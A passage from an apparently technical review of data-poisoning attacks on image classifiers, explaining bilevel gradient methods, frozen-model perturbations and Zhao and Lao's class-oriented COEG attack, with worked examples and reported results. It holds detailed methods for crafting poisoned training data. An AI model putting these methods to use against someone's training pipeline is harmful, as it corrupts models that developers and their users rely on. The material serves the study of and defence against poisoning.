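| CTT towards airplane | ships and trucks | into airplane | yes | 25 points |
| CFT of trucks | trucks | into any wrong class | yes | 50 points |
| Attack success rate, truck to airplane | trucks | into airplane | usually not | 55% |

For a single class, CTT is the success rate minus the rate at which the clean model already made the same mistake. CFT differs more from the success rate. If the 60 misclassified trucks had split evenly between airplanes and ships, CFT would still be 50 points, but the success rate would be 30% and the overall CTT 12.5 points. CFT better suits a COES attacker who only wants trucks to go unrecognised, while the success rate better suits one who wants them classified as airplanes.

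A success rate means little without the clean rate for comparison. Perifanis and Pavlidis report both, and the two rates show that their attack on 21% of the circles had no effect. Backdoor attacks need a second comparison, with images that lack the trigger, because their success rate is measured on images that carry it. In Dahme's backdoor version of the truck attack, the success rate was 94.87% on trucks both with and without the trigger, so the trigger added nothing to the effect of the false labels.

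Definitions also vary between papers. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the attackers swapped classes in pairs, and the success rate is the share of all test images that the model classified according to the swap. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of participants malicious and no defence, it was 32.8%. That figure could mean that every class lost about a third of its images or that three classes lost nearly all of theirs. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), averaging the success rates of single-target attacks over randomly chosen test images also hides how much harder some images are to attack than others.

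In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) studied a system in which vehicles jointly train a classifier of road surfaces. They report recall on the attacked class and the attack success rate alongside overall accuracy. They also report a version of accuracy that accounts for safety, because some errors are more harmful than others. A car that mistakes an uneven road for a smooth one may crash, while a car that makes the reverse mistake only slows down. CTT, CFT and the success rate count all errors equally, so two attacks with the same score can differ greatly in the harm they do.

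## How gradients are used to design poisoned data

An attacker designing a poisoned image has to set the brightness of every pixel (784 in an MNIST digit) and sees the effect only after training. Trying images at random would take far too long, so attackers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel.

### The gradient and its hard term

Suppose the attacker adds a single poisoned image xₚ with a fixed label. J(θ, xₚ) is the developer's training loss, summed over the clean data and the poisoned image. A is the attacker's score, which in an ordinary availability attack is the trained model's loss on a clean validation set. The bilevel problem is then

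maximise over xₚ: A(θ*), where θ* = arg min over θ of J(θ, xₚ)

The poisoned image isn't in the validation set, so it affects A only through the trained weights θ*. By the chain rule,

dA/dxₚ = D · ∇θA

The factor ∇θA contains the slope of the validation loss with respect to each weight, and one round of backpropagation computes it. D is harder to compute. It is a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each weight, and each entry is how far one trained weight would move if one pixel of the poisoned image became slightly brighter. To measure D directly, the attacker would have to retrain the model once for every pixel.

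A property of finished training offers a way round this. At the minimum of the training loss, every slope is zero:

∇θJ(θ*, xₚ) = 0

This is the stationarity condition. If the attacker changes a pixel, the slopes are no longer zero at the old weights, and the weights have to move by just enough to bring them back to zero. In symbols,

M + D · H = 0

where M records how much each pixel disturbs each slope. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope responds to each weight. With p weights, it has p rows and p columns. Solving for D and substituting it into the chain rule gives

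dA/dxₚ = −M · H⁻¹ · ∇θA

The attacker changes the pixel values by a small step in this direction, resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, retrains the model, and repeats until A stops rising. When there are several poisoned images, Muñoz-González and colleagues adjust one at a time while holding the others fixed, and make several passes over the set.

The formula requires that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Neural networks generally meet neither requirement, but logistic regression meets both if the developer adds a penalty on large weights, because its training loss is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses this shape to replace the inner training problem with its stationarity condition, without any approximation.

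### A model with one weight

A simple example is a classifier with a single weight w, which assigns an input x to class +1 if wx is positive and to class −1 if wx is negative. Its loss on an example with label y is ½(wx − y)². The clean training data are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, so training gives w = 1 and no errors.

The attacker adds a third example at xₚ = 1 with the label −1. The slope of the training loss is now

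2(w − 1) + xₚ(wxₚ + 1)

which is zero when w = (2 − xₚ)/(2 + xₚ²), or 1/3. The attacker's score is the loss on a clean validation input, x = 1 with label +1. That loss is ½(w − 1)², or 0.222.

To find out which way to move xₚ, the attacker needs three numbers:

- H = 2 + xₚ² = 3, the change in the slope per unit of w.
- M = 2wxₚ + 1 = 1.667, the change in the slope per unit of xₚ.
- ∇θA = w − 1 = −0.667, the change in the validation loss per unit of w.

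The hard term is D = −M/H = −0.556, so raising xₚ lowers the trained weight. Multiplying D by −0.667 gives a gradient of 0.370, so moving xₚ from 1 to 1.1 should raise the validation loss by about 0.037. Retraining confirms this, as w falls to 0.280 and the loss rises to 0.259. If the attacker keeps raising xₚ, w reaches zero at xₚ = 2. Just above that value, w is negative and the classifier misclassifies both clean examples.

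If the attacker instead wants a particular wrong answer, they can relabel the validation input as −1 and minimise ½(w + 1)², whose slope is 1.333. Multiplying this by the same D of −0.556 gives −0.741, and since the attacker wants this loss to fall, xₚ should again go up. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so both goals move xₚ in the same direction. With ten classes they would usually require different changes to the image, but M and H would still be the same for a given poisoned image and trained model. An attacker with a COEG or COES goal therefore changes only the outer loss, for instance by relabelling the validation set.

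### Avoiding the matrix

Inverting H takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p², where p is the number of weights. The convolutional network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked is small by today's standards, with about 450,000 weights, but its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

The attacker doesn't need the whole inverse, only the product H⁻¹ · ∇θA, which is a single list of p numbers. Call it v. It solves the equation Hv = ∇θA, and a standard method called conjugate gradient finds it by improving a guess step by step. Each step requires the product of H with some list z, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate that:

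Hz ≈ [∇θJ(θ + hz) − ∇θJ(θ)] / h

where h is a small number. In the one-weight example, the slope of the training loss is 3w − 1. It is zero at w = 1/3 and 0.03 when w is larger by 0.01. Dividing 0.03 by 0.01 gives 3, which is H, and no second derivative was necessary. Researchers call this a Hessian-vector product. A similar calculation handles M.

These products solve the memory problem, but they still depend on the stationarity condition, so the model has to be trained almost exactly to the minimum of its training loss after every small change to the poison. Developers rarely train neural networks that far. Until 2017, researchers had used the implicit formula only against models with bowl-shaped training losses.

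### Running training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation drops the requirement of a minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues borrowed it from work on choosing training settings. It treats the trained model as the result of T steps of gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇θJ(θₜ, xₚ)

where η is the learning rate. Every step is an ordinary formula containing xₚ, so the final weights are a long but differentiable function of the poisoned image. Backpropagation can go through the training steps in the same way as it goes through the layers of a network.

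If training in the one-weight example starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight after one step is 0.1 and its slope with respect to xₚ is −0.1. After ten steps the weight is 0.324 and the slope is −0.513, within 8% of the −0.556 that complete training gives. A short training run can therefore give a good estimate of the gradient, but a single step is too short here.

Ordinary backpropagation would need the weights from all T steps in memory. The 2017 algorithm stores only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by adding back what gradient descent subtracted at each step. As it works backward, it sums each step's contribution to the pixel gradient, using Hessian-vector products. Its running time is proportional to T, but its memory use doesn't grow with T.

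The printed algorithm reverses each step only approximately, because it uses the slope at the weights after the step instead of before it. In the example, reversing the second step from 0.17 would give a weight of 0.121, but the true value is 0.1. A smaller learning rate reduces this error.

### What the attack achieved in 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried the attack on spam filters trained on 100 emails. When 15% of the training data were poisoned, the error rates of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and the error rate of a neural network with ten hidden units rose to as much as 25%. Poison designed against one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other and somewhat less well on the neural network.

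The error-generic attack on handwritten digits targeted a logistic classifier trained on 1,000 images and added up to 60 poisoned ones, fewer than 6% of the total. Each poisoned image began as a copy of a training image with a random new label, and the attack then adjusted its pixels using gradients from 60 steps of training. The error rate almost doubled, whereas flipping the same number of labels at random raised it much less. The damage was spread fairly evenly over the digits, although 5 was easier to poison than most. The error-specific attack that made the classifier mistake 8s for 3s used the same procedure with the relabelled validation set.

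To test the attack on the convolutional network, the researchers added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. The network's error rate rose only slightly, and the change wasn't significant. In the same setting, the attack raised a logistic classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Poison made for the logistic classifier had no effect on the network.

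Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to so little poison. But a gradient attack finds a local optimum near its starting image, and much more damaging poison may exist elsewhere, so its failure doesn't show that no effective poison exists. This is hard to settle even for logistic regression, where Costa and colleagues gave their exact version of the problem to a solver that searches for the best possible attack, using eight datasets. Their reformulation produced much tighter limits on how much damage any attack could do, but proving that a given attack was the best remained difficult.

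### Better gradients since then

More accurate gradients produce stronger poison. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) replaced the Hessian with KFAC, an approximation that takes less computation. KFAC treats each layer separately and represents that layer's part of the Hessian with two small tables. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 62.5 billion entries, compared with 500,000 in the two KFAC tables combined.

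They added this approximation to an existing bilevel attack and compared the results at a poison fraction of 3%:

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Drop with label flipping | Drop with the earlier attack | Drop with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 1.52 points | 2.78 points | 5.40 points |
| Simple neural network, MNIST | 98.02% | 0.05 points | 1.48 points | 3.99 points |
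| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 0.17 points | 2.04 points | 3.44 points |

The attack on the convolutional network also became faster, taking 6.2 hours instead of 21.5. So neural networks probably seemed resilient to earlier attacks partly because those attacks were weak. A loss of 3.44 points in overall accuracy would hardly make a classifier useless, but if it all fell on one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, that class's accuracy would drop by about 34 points. Liao and colleagues attacked overall accuracy, so it is an open question whether their method can concentrate the damage in one class.

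### Holding a clean model fixed

Other researchers gave up on the inner problem altogether. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, train one model on clean data, freeze its weights θ₀ and alter every training image xᵢ by a small amount δᵢ:

maximise over δ: Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ₀), yᵢ), with no pixel changing by more than ε

This is an evasion attack like that of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it takes 250 small steps instead of one. The attacker then releases the altered images, with their correct labels, as training data. The objective doesn't include a validation set, and the attacker never retrains the model.

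In the class-targeted variant, each class has an assigned wrong class g(y), and the attacker minimises the frozen model's loss on that label:

minimise over δ: Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ₀), g(yᵢ))

If g maps dogs to cats, the attack adds a faint pattern to every dog picture so that the frozen model classifies it as a cat, but the label remains "dog".

Fowl and colleagues then trained new ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the altered images and tested them on clean ones:

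| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Altered towards any wrong class, ε = 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Altered towards an assigned class, ε = 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Altered towards any wrong class, ε = 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Altered towards an assigned class, ε = 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing among ten classes, so the networks had learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues found that the errors reverse the alterations. For example, a network trained on dog images with cat patterns learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", and it then classifies real cats as dogs. When they gave the altered images the labels that the frozen model assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the patterns contained useful information about the wrong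 class.

They attribute the class-targeted variant's large advantage on ImageNet to the number of classes. When no target class is assigned, the alterations push images into a fairly small number of the 1,000 classes, and the network may learn to ignore patterns that don't help it tell classes apart.

Fowl and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a COES attack. They altered only the face images of certain people in a face-recognition dataset, where each person is a class. The trained model recognised those people 8% of the time, compared with 86% without the attack. But this result required altering those people's own training images, and an outside attacker would rarely control all the examples of a class.

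### A generator trained against a changing model

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, had earlier found a compromise between solving the full problem and using a frozen model. They trained a second neural network, a generator, to alter each image. In each of 500 rounds, they trained a new classifier on the altered images and recorded its weights along the way. From each set of recorded weights, they took one trial training step on the altered images, measured the resulting loss on clean images, and adjusted the generator to increase that loss. This method therefore accounted for how the poison changes the weights, but only one step ahead.

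A classifier trained on the resulting MNIST images classified 0.25% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.32% without the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the alterations instead of the pictures. When Feng and colleagues gave the MNIST classifier only the alterations for test digits, without the digits themselves, it predicted the right class 95.15% of the time.

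In Feng and colleagues' label-specific variant, the attacker chooses a rule for the errors and minimises the loss on clean images, using the labels the rule assigns. Their rule was that each digit should be classified as the next one, with 9s classified as 0s. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 79.7% of test digits. Under the ordinary version of the attack, almost every answer was wrong, but practically none followed the rule. A rule that assigned every digit to the same class would be the same as the COEG goal.

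Training a generator to gain this extra control takes five to seven days on one graphics processor, even for simple datasets, according to Fowl and colleagues. In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, the generator's images reduced accuracy to 31.10%, while images made with the frozen model reduced it to 6.25%.

### What the shortcut gives up

Both teams mainly considered an attacker who alters the entire training set. This assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting others train on them, but rarely for an outsider who contributes some of a developer's data. Feng and colleagues distinguish their work from data poisoning for this reason.

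Freezing the model removes D, the hard term, from the calculation. The attacker no longer estimates how the poison will change the weights or how much the clean data will counteract that change. This omission hardly matters when the training set contains no clean data. Fowl and colleagues also tested mixtures of clean and poisoned images. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the trained model was 93.65% accurate, compared with 93.90% for a model trained on the clean images alone, so the poison had almost no effect. When only 10% of the images were clean, adding the poisoned ones raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%.

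Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, found the same pattern in seven attacks of this kind. They also proposed an attack for training sets that are only partly poisoned. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model on CIFAR-10, where a clean model reached 94.1% and all the attacks could change each pixel by up to 25/255:

| Share of images poisoned | Frozen model (Fowl and colleagues) | Generator (Feng and colleagues) | Yu and Sakuma |
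|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| 80% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| 60% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 40% | 91.9% | 92.9% | 72.0% |

They attribute this to a conflict between the two levels of the problem. Clean training images come from the same source as clean test images, so training steps that lower the loss on clean training images also tend to lower the test loss, which the attacker wants to raise. This may also explain why the attack on faces worked even though most of the dataset was clean. If all of a person's training images are poisoned, the model has no clean images of that person to learn from.

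Yu and Sakuma avoid the conflict by giving the attacker a different goal. They train a deliberately bad model on wrong labels, then adjust the poisoned images so that a model trained on both clean and poisoned images has weights close to the bad model's. In principle the bad model could fail on a single class, which would make this a COES attack, but their experiments are about overall accuracy. The method needs many poisoned images and quite visible changes. With 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy was still 88.4%, and with pixel changes of up to 8/255, accuracy stayed above 90% even when 80% were poisoned.

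The frozen model is a better approximation when the developer fine-tunes a pretrained network that the attacker also has, because training then starts from the weights the attacker used. Zhao and Lao use the approximation in this setting. It also remains common in other settings. For example, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on models that keep adapting while in use, in which the attacker uses the model's current weights in place of the weights it will have after adapting.

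### Whether the full problem is worth solving

For linear classifiers, an attacker may not need to consider training. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) place the poison where examples of one class are most densely packed and give it the label of another class. To make each poisoned image, they blend a few real images of the first class and use gradients to adjust the proportions until the blend is as typical of that class as possible. For MNIST, blending 15 images was enough, so the attacker had to choose 15 proportions instead of 784 pixel values. The method uses neither the developer's training data nor the model's weights.

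They compared it with bilevel attacks on two linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. It did similar damage, and sometimes more when the classifier had only a weak penalty on large weights. It took about 11 seconds to make 100 poisoned digits, while the bilevel attacks took between 123 and 460 seconds. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it took 9 seconds, while the bilevel attacks took more than four and a half hours in the slower cases.

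These were easy targets, since most tests involved only two classes and the rest three. Poison made by such a simple rule may also be easy to recognise, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports high accuracy for defences built specifically against this attack. But the result shows that a bilevel attack should beat more than random label flipping before anyone credits its success to the optimisation. A mislabelled but very typical image is a stronger baseline. It also suits class-oriented attacks, because the attacker chooses both the class to imitate and the label to give it.

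Bilevel methods don't always beat simpler ones on neural networks. When Liao and colleagues altered the whole CIFAR-10 training set, their improved bilevel method reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 42.33% in 3.8 hours. A simpler method, which doesn't solve the bilevel problem, reduced it to 32.71% in less than half an hour. But at a poison fraction of 3%, their bilevel attack clearly beat label flipping. Estimating how the weights respond therefore seems most useful when the poison is mixed with a large amount of clean data.

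### Turning malicious gradients into images

In federated learning, a malicious participant can send any list of numbers as a gradient, which can ruin a neural network. A data poisoner has much less freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the weights of most networks, and many gradients may not correspond to any image. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether poisoned images could still do the same damage.

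In one attack, the attacker computes a malicious gradient and then searches for images and labels whose gradient matches it as closely as possible. This technique, called gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that participants share. The most effective malicious gradient tested was the average of the honest gradients, shifted by a carefully chosen multiple of their usual variation.

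With 1% of each training batch poisoned, three out of four training runs of a small convolutional network broke down under plain gradient descent. The poisoned inputs had pixel values in the normal range but didn't have to look like anything. The attack was weaker when they had to stay close to real pictures.

Poisoned images were still less powerful than direct gradients. Against Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step, direct gradient attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, with 1% of the gradients malicious. Poisoned images at the same level lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to about 66.4%. At 20% poisoning, the best accuracy was still above 61%, although the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach it instead of four.

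The attacker in these experiments could also see the model's current weights at every training step and make new poisoned images to suit them, which few attackers can do. This meant that no fixed set of images had to work for the whole of training. Bouaziz and colleagues leave it to future work to limit how often the attacker can do this and to test how well the attack works when the attacker can only estimate the weights.

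## Pushing every input into one class: the COEG attack

An attacker who wants a classifier to label everything "airplane" could label pictures of frogs, trucks and other things "airplane" and get the developer to train on them. Zhao and Lao found that this flipped-label (FL) attack does little harm to a well-trained neural network. Their COEG attack keeps the false labels but also alters the images. The attacker computes the alterations using a fixed copy of the pretrained model and doesn't have to simulate the retraining.

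### Making a poisoned image

The method relies on the probabilities a model assigns to wrong classes. If a model gives a picture of a frog a 15% probability of being an airplane, something in the picture, perhaps a pale blue background, resembles the airplanes in the training data. Zhao and Lao hypothesise that such airplane-like features weaken the poison, and that a picture with only frog features, labelled "airplane", would expand the airplane class the most.

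Let fₖ(x) be the logit of class k for image x, o the true class of the seed image and s the supplanter class. The attacker wants a high logit for the true class and low logits for all others, and so minimises

L(x) = Σ λₖ fₖ(x) − fₒ(x), summed over all classes k ≠ o

The weight λₖ sets how much class k matters. (The published equation puts λₖ in front of the whole sum, where its index has no meaning.) Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Class-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, an earlier version of the paper, wrote the same goal as a loss that pulls the true-class logit towards plus infinity and the others towards minus infinity. They expected this to lower the entropy of the model's output as well:

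H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability.

They then reduced the objective to two classes, the true one and the supplanter:

L(x) = λ fₛ(x) − fₒ(x)

Their reason was that the full sum would take too much computation with hundreds or thousands of classes. The reduction in computation is probably small, since backpropagation finds the gradient of a weighted sum of logits in one pass, however many logits it contains. A better reason may be that, with 1,000 equally weighted classes, the 999 unwanted logits would outweigh the true one. The drawback is that nothing now keeps the other classes' logits low. A change that raises the "frog" logit might also raise the "deer" logit, so the entropy may not fall.

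The attack, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, then works as follows:

1. Pick a seed image from any class except the supplanter.
2. Compute the slope of L for every pixel, and move every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that lowers L: xₚ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ(λfₛ − fₒ)).
3. Reset any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, which is called clipping.
4. Repeat for at most T steps, but stop early if a step raises the supplanter logit or lowers the true-class logit.
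5. Label the result as the supplanter class.

Take an image with three pixels, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights for "frog" are 3, −1 and 1, and those for "airplane" are 1, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the slopes of L are −2, 2 and 1, so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the other two. With ε = 0.2 and clipping at each step, the results are:

| Image | Pixels | Frog logit | Airplane logit | Gap |
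|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| After one step | 1.0, 0.0, 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| After two steps | 1.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| One step the opposite way | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The second step widens the gap but lowers the frog logit from 3.3 to 3.1, so the attack stops. Zhao and Lao apply this stopping rule after changing the image but don't specify whether the attacker should undo the last change.

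The last row is an evasion attack, which uses the same slopes in the opposite direction. It makes the frog look less like a frog to the model, until the model mistakes it for an airplane. In poisoning, the attacker instead makes the frog look more like a frog, and the false label causes the harm.

The experiments used λ = 1, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.5 for ImageNet. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a step of 0.3 was nearly ten times the largest change Fowl and colleagues allowed in their tests, and a viewer would notice it.

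### The direct gradient method

Besides FL, Zhao and Lao used the direct gradient method (DGM) as a baseline. It comes from *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The attacker gives an image a false label, trains the model on it for one step and measures the loss on a group of ordinary images. The attacker then changes one pixel slightly and repeats the training step and the measurement. The difference in loss gives the slope for that pixel. After doing this for every pixel, the attacker changes each pixel's value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

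Unlike Algorithm 1, DGM accounts for how the poison changes the weights, though only one step ahead. But updating a CIFAR-10 image once requires measuring this effect 3,072 times, once for each number in the image, whereas Algorithm 1 needs a single backward pass. When Yang and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 ordinary images, making one poisoned CIFAR-10 image took nearly an hour. They also trained a generator that made one in 14 seconds, and its images did almost the same damage.

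In their tests, a single DGM image reduced the accuracy of a small MNIST network from 96.82% to 8.84%, and that of a CIFAR-10 network from 71.20% to 20.51%. Much of the effect came from optimising the image, since an unaltered, mislabelled digit left the network about 70% accurate in one MNIST test.

### Does a purer image explain the damage?

When a developer trains on a relabelled image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the supplanter logit is pₛ − 1. The size of this slope, 1 − pₛ, is the error signal, which determines how strongly a training step raises that logit.

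Suppose the model gives an ordinary frog picture a probability of 0.80 for "frog" and 0.15 for "airplane". With the label "airplane", its loss is 1.90 and its error signal is 0.85. If Algorithm 1 changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.01, the loss rises to 4.61. But training depends on the slope of the loss, not its size, and the error signal rises only to 0.99, about a sixth higher. That increase is too small to explain a large difference between the two attacks.

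The size of the image's features may matter more. The gradient for a layer's weights is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, a relation that Yang and colleagues also use in their derivation. The input to the final layer is a list of features h. Suppose the developer takes one training step on the poisoned image, with learning rate η, and consider only the final layer's weights. The logits of some other image, with features h′, then change by these amounts:

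- supplanter class: + η (1 − pₛ) h·h′
- any other class k: − η pₖ h·h′

Here h·h′ is the sum of the products of matching features, and the probabilities are those of the poisoned image. In LeNet-5 and VGG-9, the features entering the final layer come from units that replace negative numbers with zero, so h·h′ is never negative. One mislabelled frog image therefore pushes images of every class towards "airplane" or leaves them unchanged. If Algorithm 1 also makes every feature 1.5 times as large, the larger features and the stronger error signal together make the push about 1.75 times as large.

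The push may also last longer. An ordinary frog starts with a logit gap of ln(0.80/0.15), or 1.7, in favour of "frog", and the altered one starts with a gap of 4.6. The gap has to reach −4.6 for the model to favour "airplane" at odds of 99 to 1. That is a change of 6.3 for the ordinary frog and 9.2 for the altered one, so the altered frog's error signal stays strong for longer. Larger features partly cancel this advantage because the same change in weights then closes more of the gap. If all the features doubled, the attack would work faster but might do no more damage in the end.

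Yang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that purer images do more damage. DGM makes no assumption about which features an image should have, yet when they started from a 5 labelled "6", the method gradually made the image more like a 5. When they started from random noise labelled "6", they were surprised that the result looked like a blurry 6. The noise did less damage than the real digit, so the hypothesis might hold only for poison that starts from real images.

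The comparisons with FL and DGM can't distinguish between these explanations. Retraining the same model on images with equally enlarged features but unchanged probabilities would be a useful test.

### Training on one poisoned image

Zhao and Lao first tested an extreme case, retraining a pretrained model on only one poisoned image. On CIFAR-10, with deer as the supplanter class, the error rate rose from 20% to about 70% within 20 epochs, and the CTT rate rose from 10% to about 60%. (The published CTT rates start near 10%, probably because nothing was subtracted from them.) The baseline attacks raised the error rate by only about 8 percentage points and the CTT rate by about 0.5 points, even after 50 epochs.

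On ImageNet, one poisoned image cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73% within 20 epochs, with a CTT rate of 85.60%. Zhao and Lao reported stronger results in the earlier version, where accuracy fell to 2.15% and the CTT rate was 94.07% after no more than ten attack iterations. They also reported an error rate above 80% and a CTT rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 in that version.

A model's collapse in this test is unsurprising. If every training example has the label "deer", the model can reach a low loss by labelling everything "deer", and no clean images penalise this. Zhao and Lao raise the same objection themselves. The baselines also involved training on a single mislabelled image but did much less damage, which partly answers the objection. So the alteration made a difference on CIFAR-10, but the test doesn't show whether the attack would work against a developer who also trains on clean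 data.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. DGM would have been very slow on such large images, but FL would have needed almost no computation. ResNet-50 also contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using running averages from the training data. If these averages kept updating during training on one image, accuracy might have fallen sharply regardless of what the image showed.

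The drop in top-5 accuracy from 92.02% to 15.00% also suggests broader damage. This metric counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five with the highest logits. If retraining had only raised the supplanter class's logit, the true class would usually have stayed in the top five. The model must therefore have lost much of its ability to tell the other classes apart.

### Mixing the poison with clean images

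In a more realistic test, Zhao and Lao retrained the CIFAR-10 model on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 images that mixed poisoned and clean images. They took seed images from many classes and varied the poison fraction α. The table gives the resulting error rates. The clean model's error rate was 18.95%.

| α | FL, 100 images | COEG, 100 images | FL, 500 images | COEG, 500 images | FL, 1,000 images | COEG, 1,000 images |
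|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.95% | 18.97% | 19.21% | 23.84% | 19.65% | 36.38% |
| 0.2 | 18.92% | 19.29% | 19.54% | 37.74% | 20.84% | 47.00% |
| 0.3 | 18.79% | 19.64% | 20.37% | 54.49% | 23.05% | 49.53% |
| 0.4 | 18.92% | 20.70% | 21.20% | 64.23% | 26.10% | 51.84% |
| 0.5 | 18.99% | 22.27% | 22.41% | 70.15% | 30.14% | 55.42% |

The best evidence for the COEG attack is its comparison with FL. With 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, COEG nearly doubled the error rate, while FL barely changed it. The model assigned 31.25% of test images to the supplanter class under COEG and 12.11% under FL. With 250 poisoned images in a set of 500, those shares were 76.75% and 16.57%.

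The 100-image sets did little harm even when half the images were poisoned, partly because the model took very few training steps. With batches of 128 images and 20 epochs, it took 20 steps on the 100-image set, 80 on the 500-image set and 160 on the 1,000-image set. The poison's total effect on the weights should therefore depend roughly on the number of poisoned images, not on their share of the set.

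The FL results fit this well. With 100 poisoned images, the error rate was 19.54% in the set of 500 and 19.65% in the set of 1,000. With 200, it was 21.20% and 20.84%. The COEG results also fit with 100 poisoned images, where the error rates were 37.74% and 36.38%. But with 200, the rates were 64.23% in the smaller set and 47.00% in the larger one.

The clean images probably explain the difference. A pretrained model already classifies most of them correctly, so at first they produce small error signals and do little to counteract the poison. Once the poison makes the model misclassify them, their error signals grow and start to reverse the poison's changes to the weights. The larger set had 800 clean images and 160 training steps, compared with 300 clean images and 80 steps in the smaller one. If this explanation is right, longer training on mostly clean data could undo some of the damage,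 and measuring the error rate after each epoch would show it.

Zhao and Lao conclude that their attack is more "elastic" to changes in dataset size than FL. The table supports the narrower conclusion that the COEG attack did more damage than FL in every combination they tried, by margins ranging from 0.02 to nearly 48 percentage points.

### Learning rates and repeated images

The mixed-data tests used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Zhao and Lao had trained the original model at a rate that started at 0.01 and halved every 25 epochs for 250 epochs, ending at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They chose a similar rate for retraining so that large steps wouldn't damage the model by themselves. In the earlier version's single-image tests, smaller learning rates weakened the attack and delayed its full effect, but it still did clearly more damage than the baselines.

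The tiny learning rate may also explain why DGM did so poorly in their experiments after working well for Yang and colleagues. DGM estimates the effect of one training step, and one step at that rate hardly changes the weights. The two teams also attacked different networks, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

To find out whether more poison would make up for a low learning rate, Zhao and Lao repeated the same poisoned image:

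| Copies of the image | Error, COEG | CTT, COEG | Error, DGM | CTT, DGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 23.32% | 23.4% | 11.52% |
| 100 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| 500 | 41.1% | 16.5% | 22.6% | 10.6% |

They infer that the poisoned images need to be diverse. But if the training loss is averaged over the batch, as is usual, a batch of 100 identical images has exactly the same gradient as one image, so copies within a batch couldn't have helped, whether or not diversity matters. The copies also can't explain the 13.7-point drop in the COEG error rate, which may come from random variation between runs or from some other difference in the training. If it is random variation, small differences elsewhere in these experiments mean little.

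The same test shows that a high error rate isn't enough for a COEG attack. With one image, the error rate was 54.8%, but the model assigned only 23.32% of images to the supplanter class, so fewer than half of the errors could have gone there. With the mixed set of 500 images and α = 0.5, at least 95% of the errors went to that class. Seeds from many classes may help direct errors to the supplanter, which would be better evidence for diversity than the repeated images, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

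### Different seeds and supplanters

The choice of seed image and supplanter class could also affect the results. On MNIST, Zhao and Lao tried two seed images with 4 as the supplanter class. The COEG attack produced an error rate of 71.11% from an image of a 1 and 85.50% from an image of a 6, out of a maximum of about 90%. The FL attack produced 27.59% and 19.00%, so unless 19.00% is a misprint, the two attacks worked better with different seeds.

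On CIFAR-10 they used the same frog image with different supplanter classes. Averaged over these classes, the results were:

| Attack | Error rate | CTT rate |
|---|---|---|
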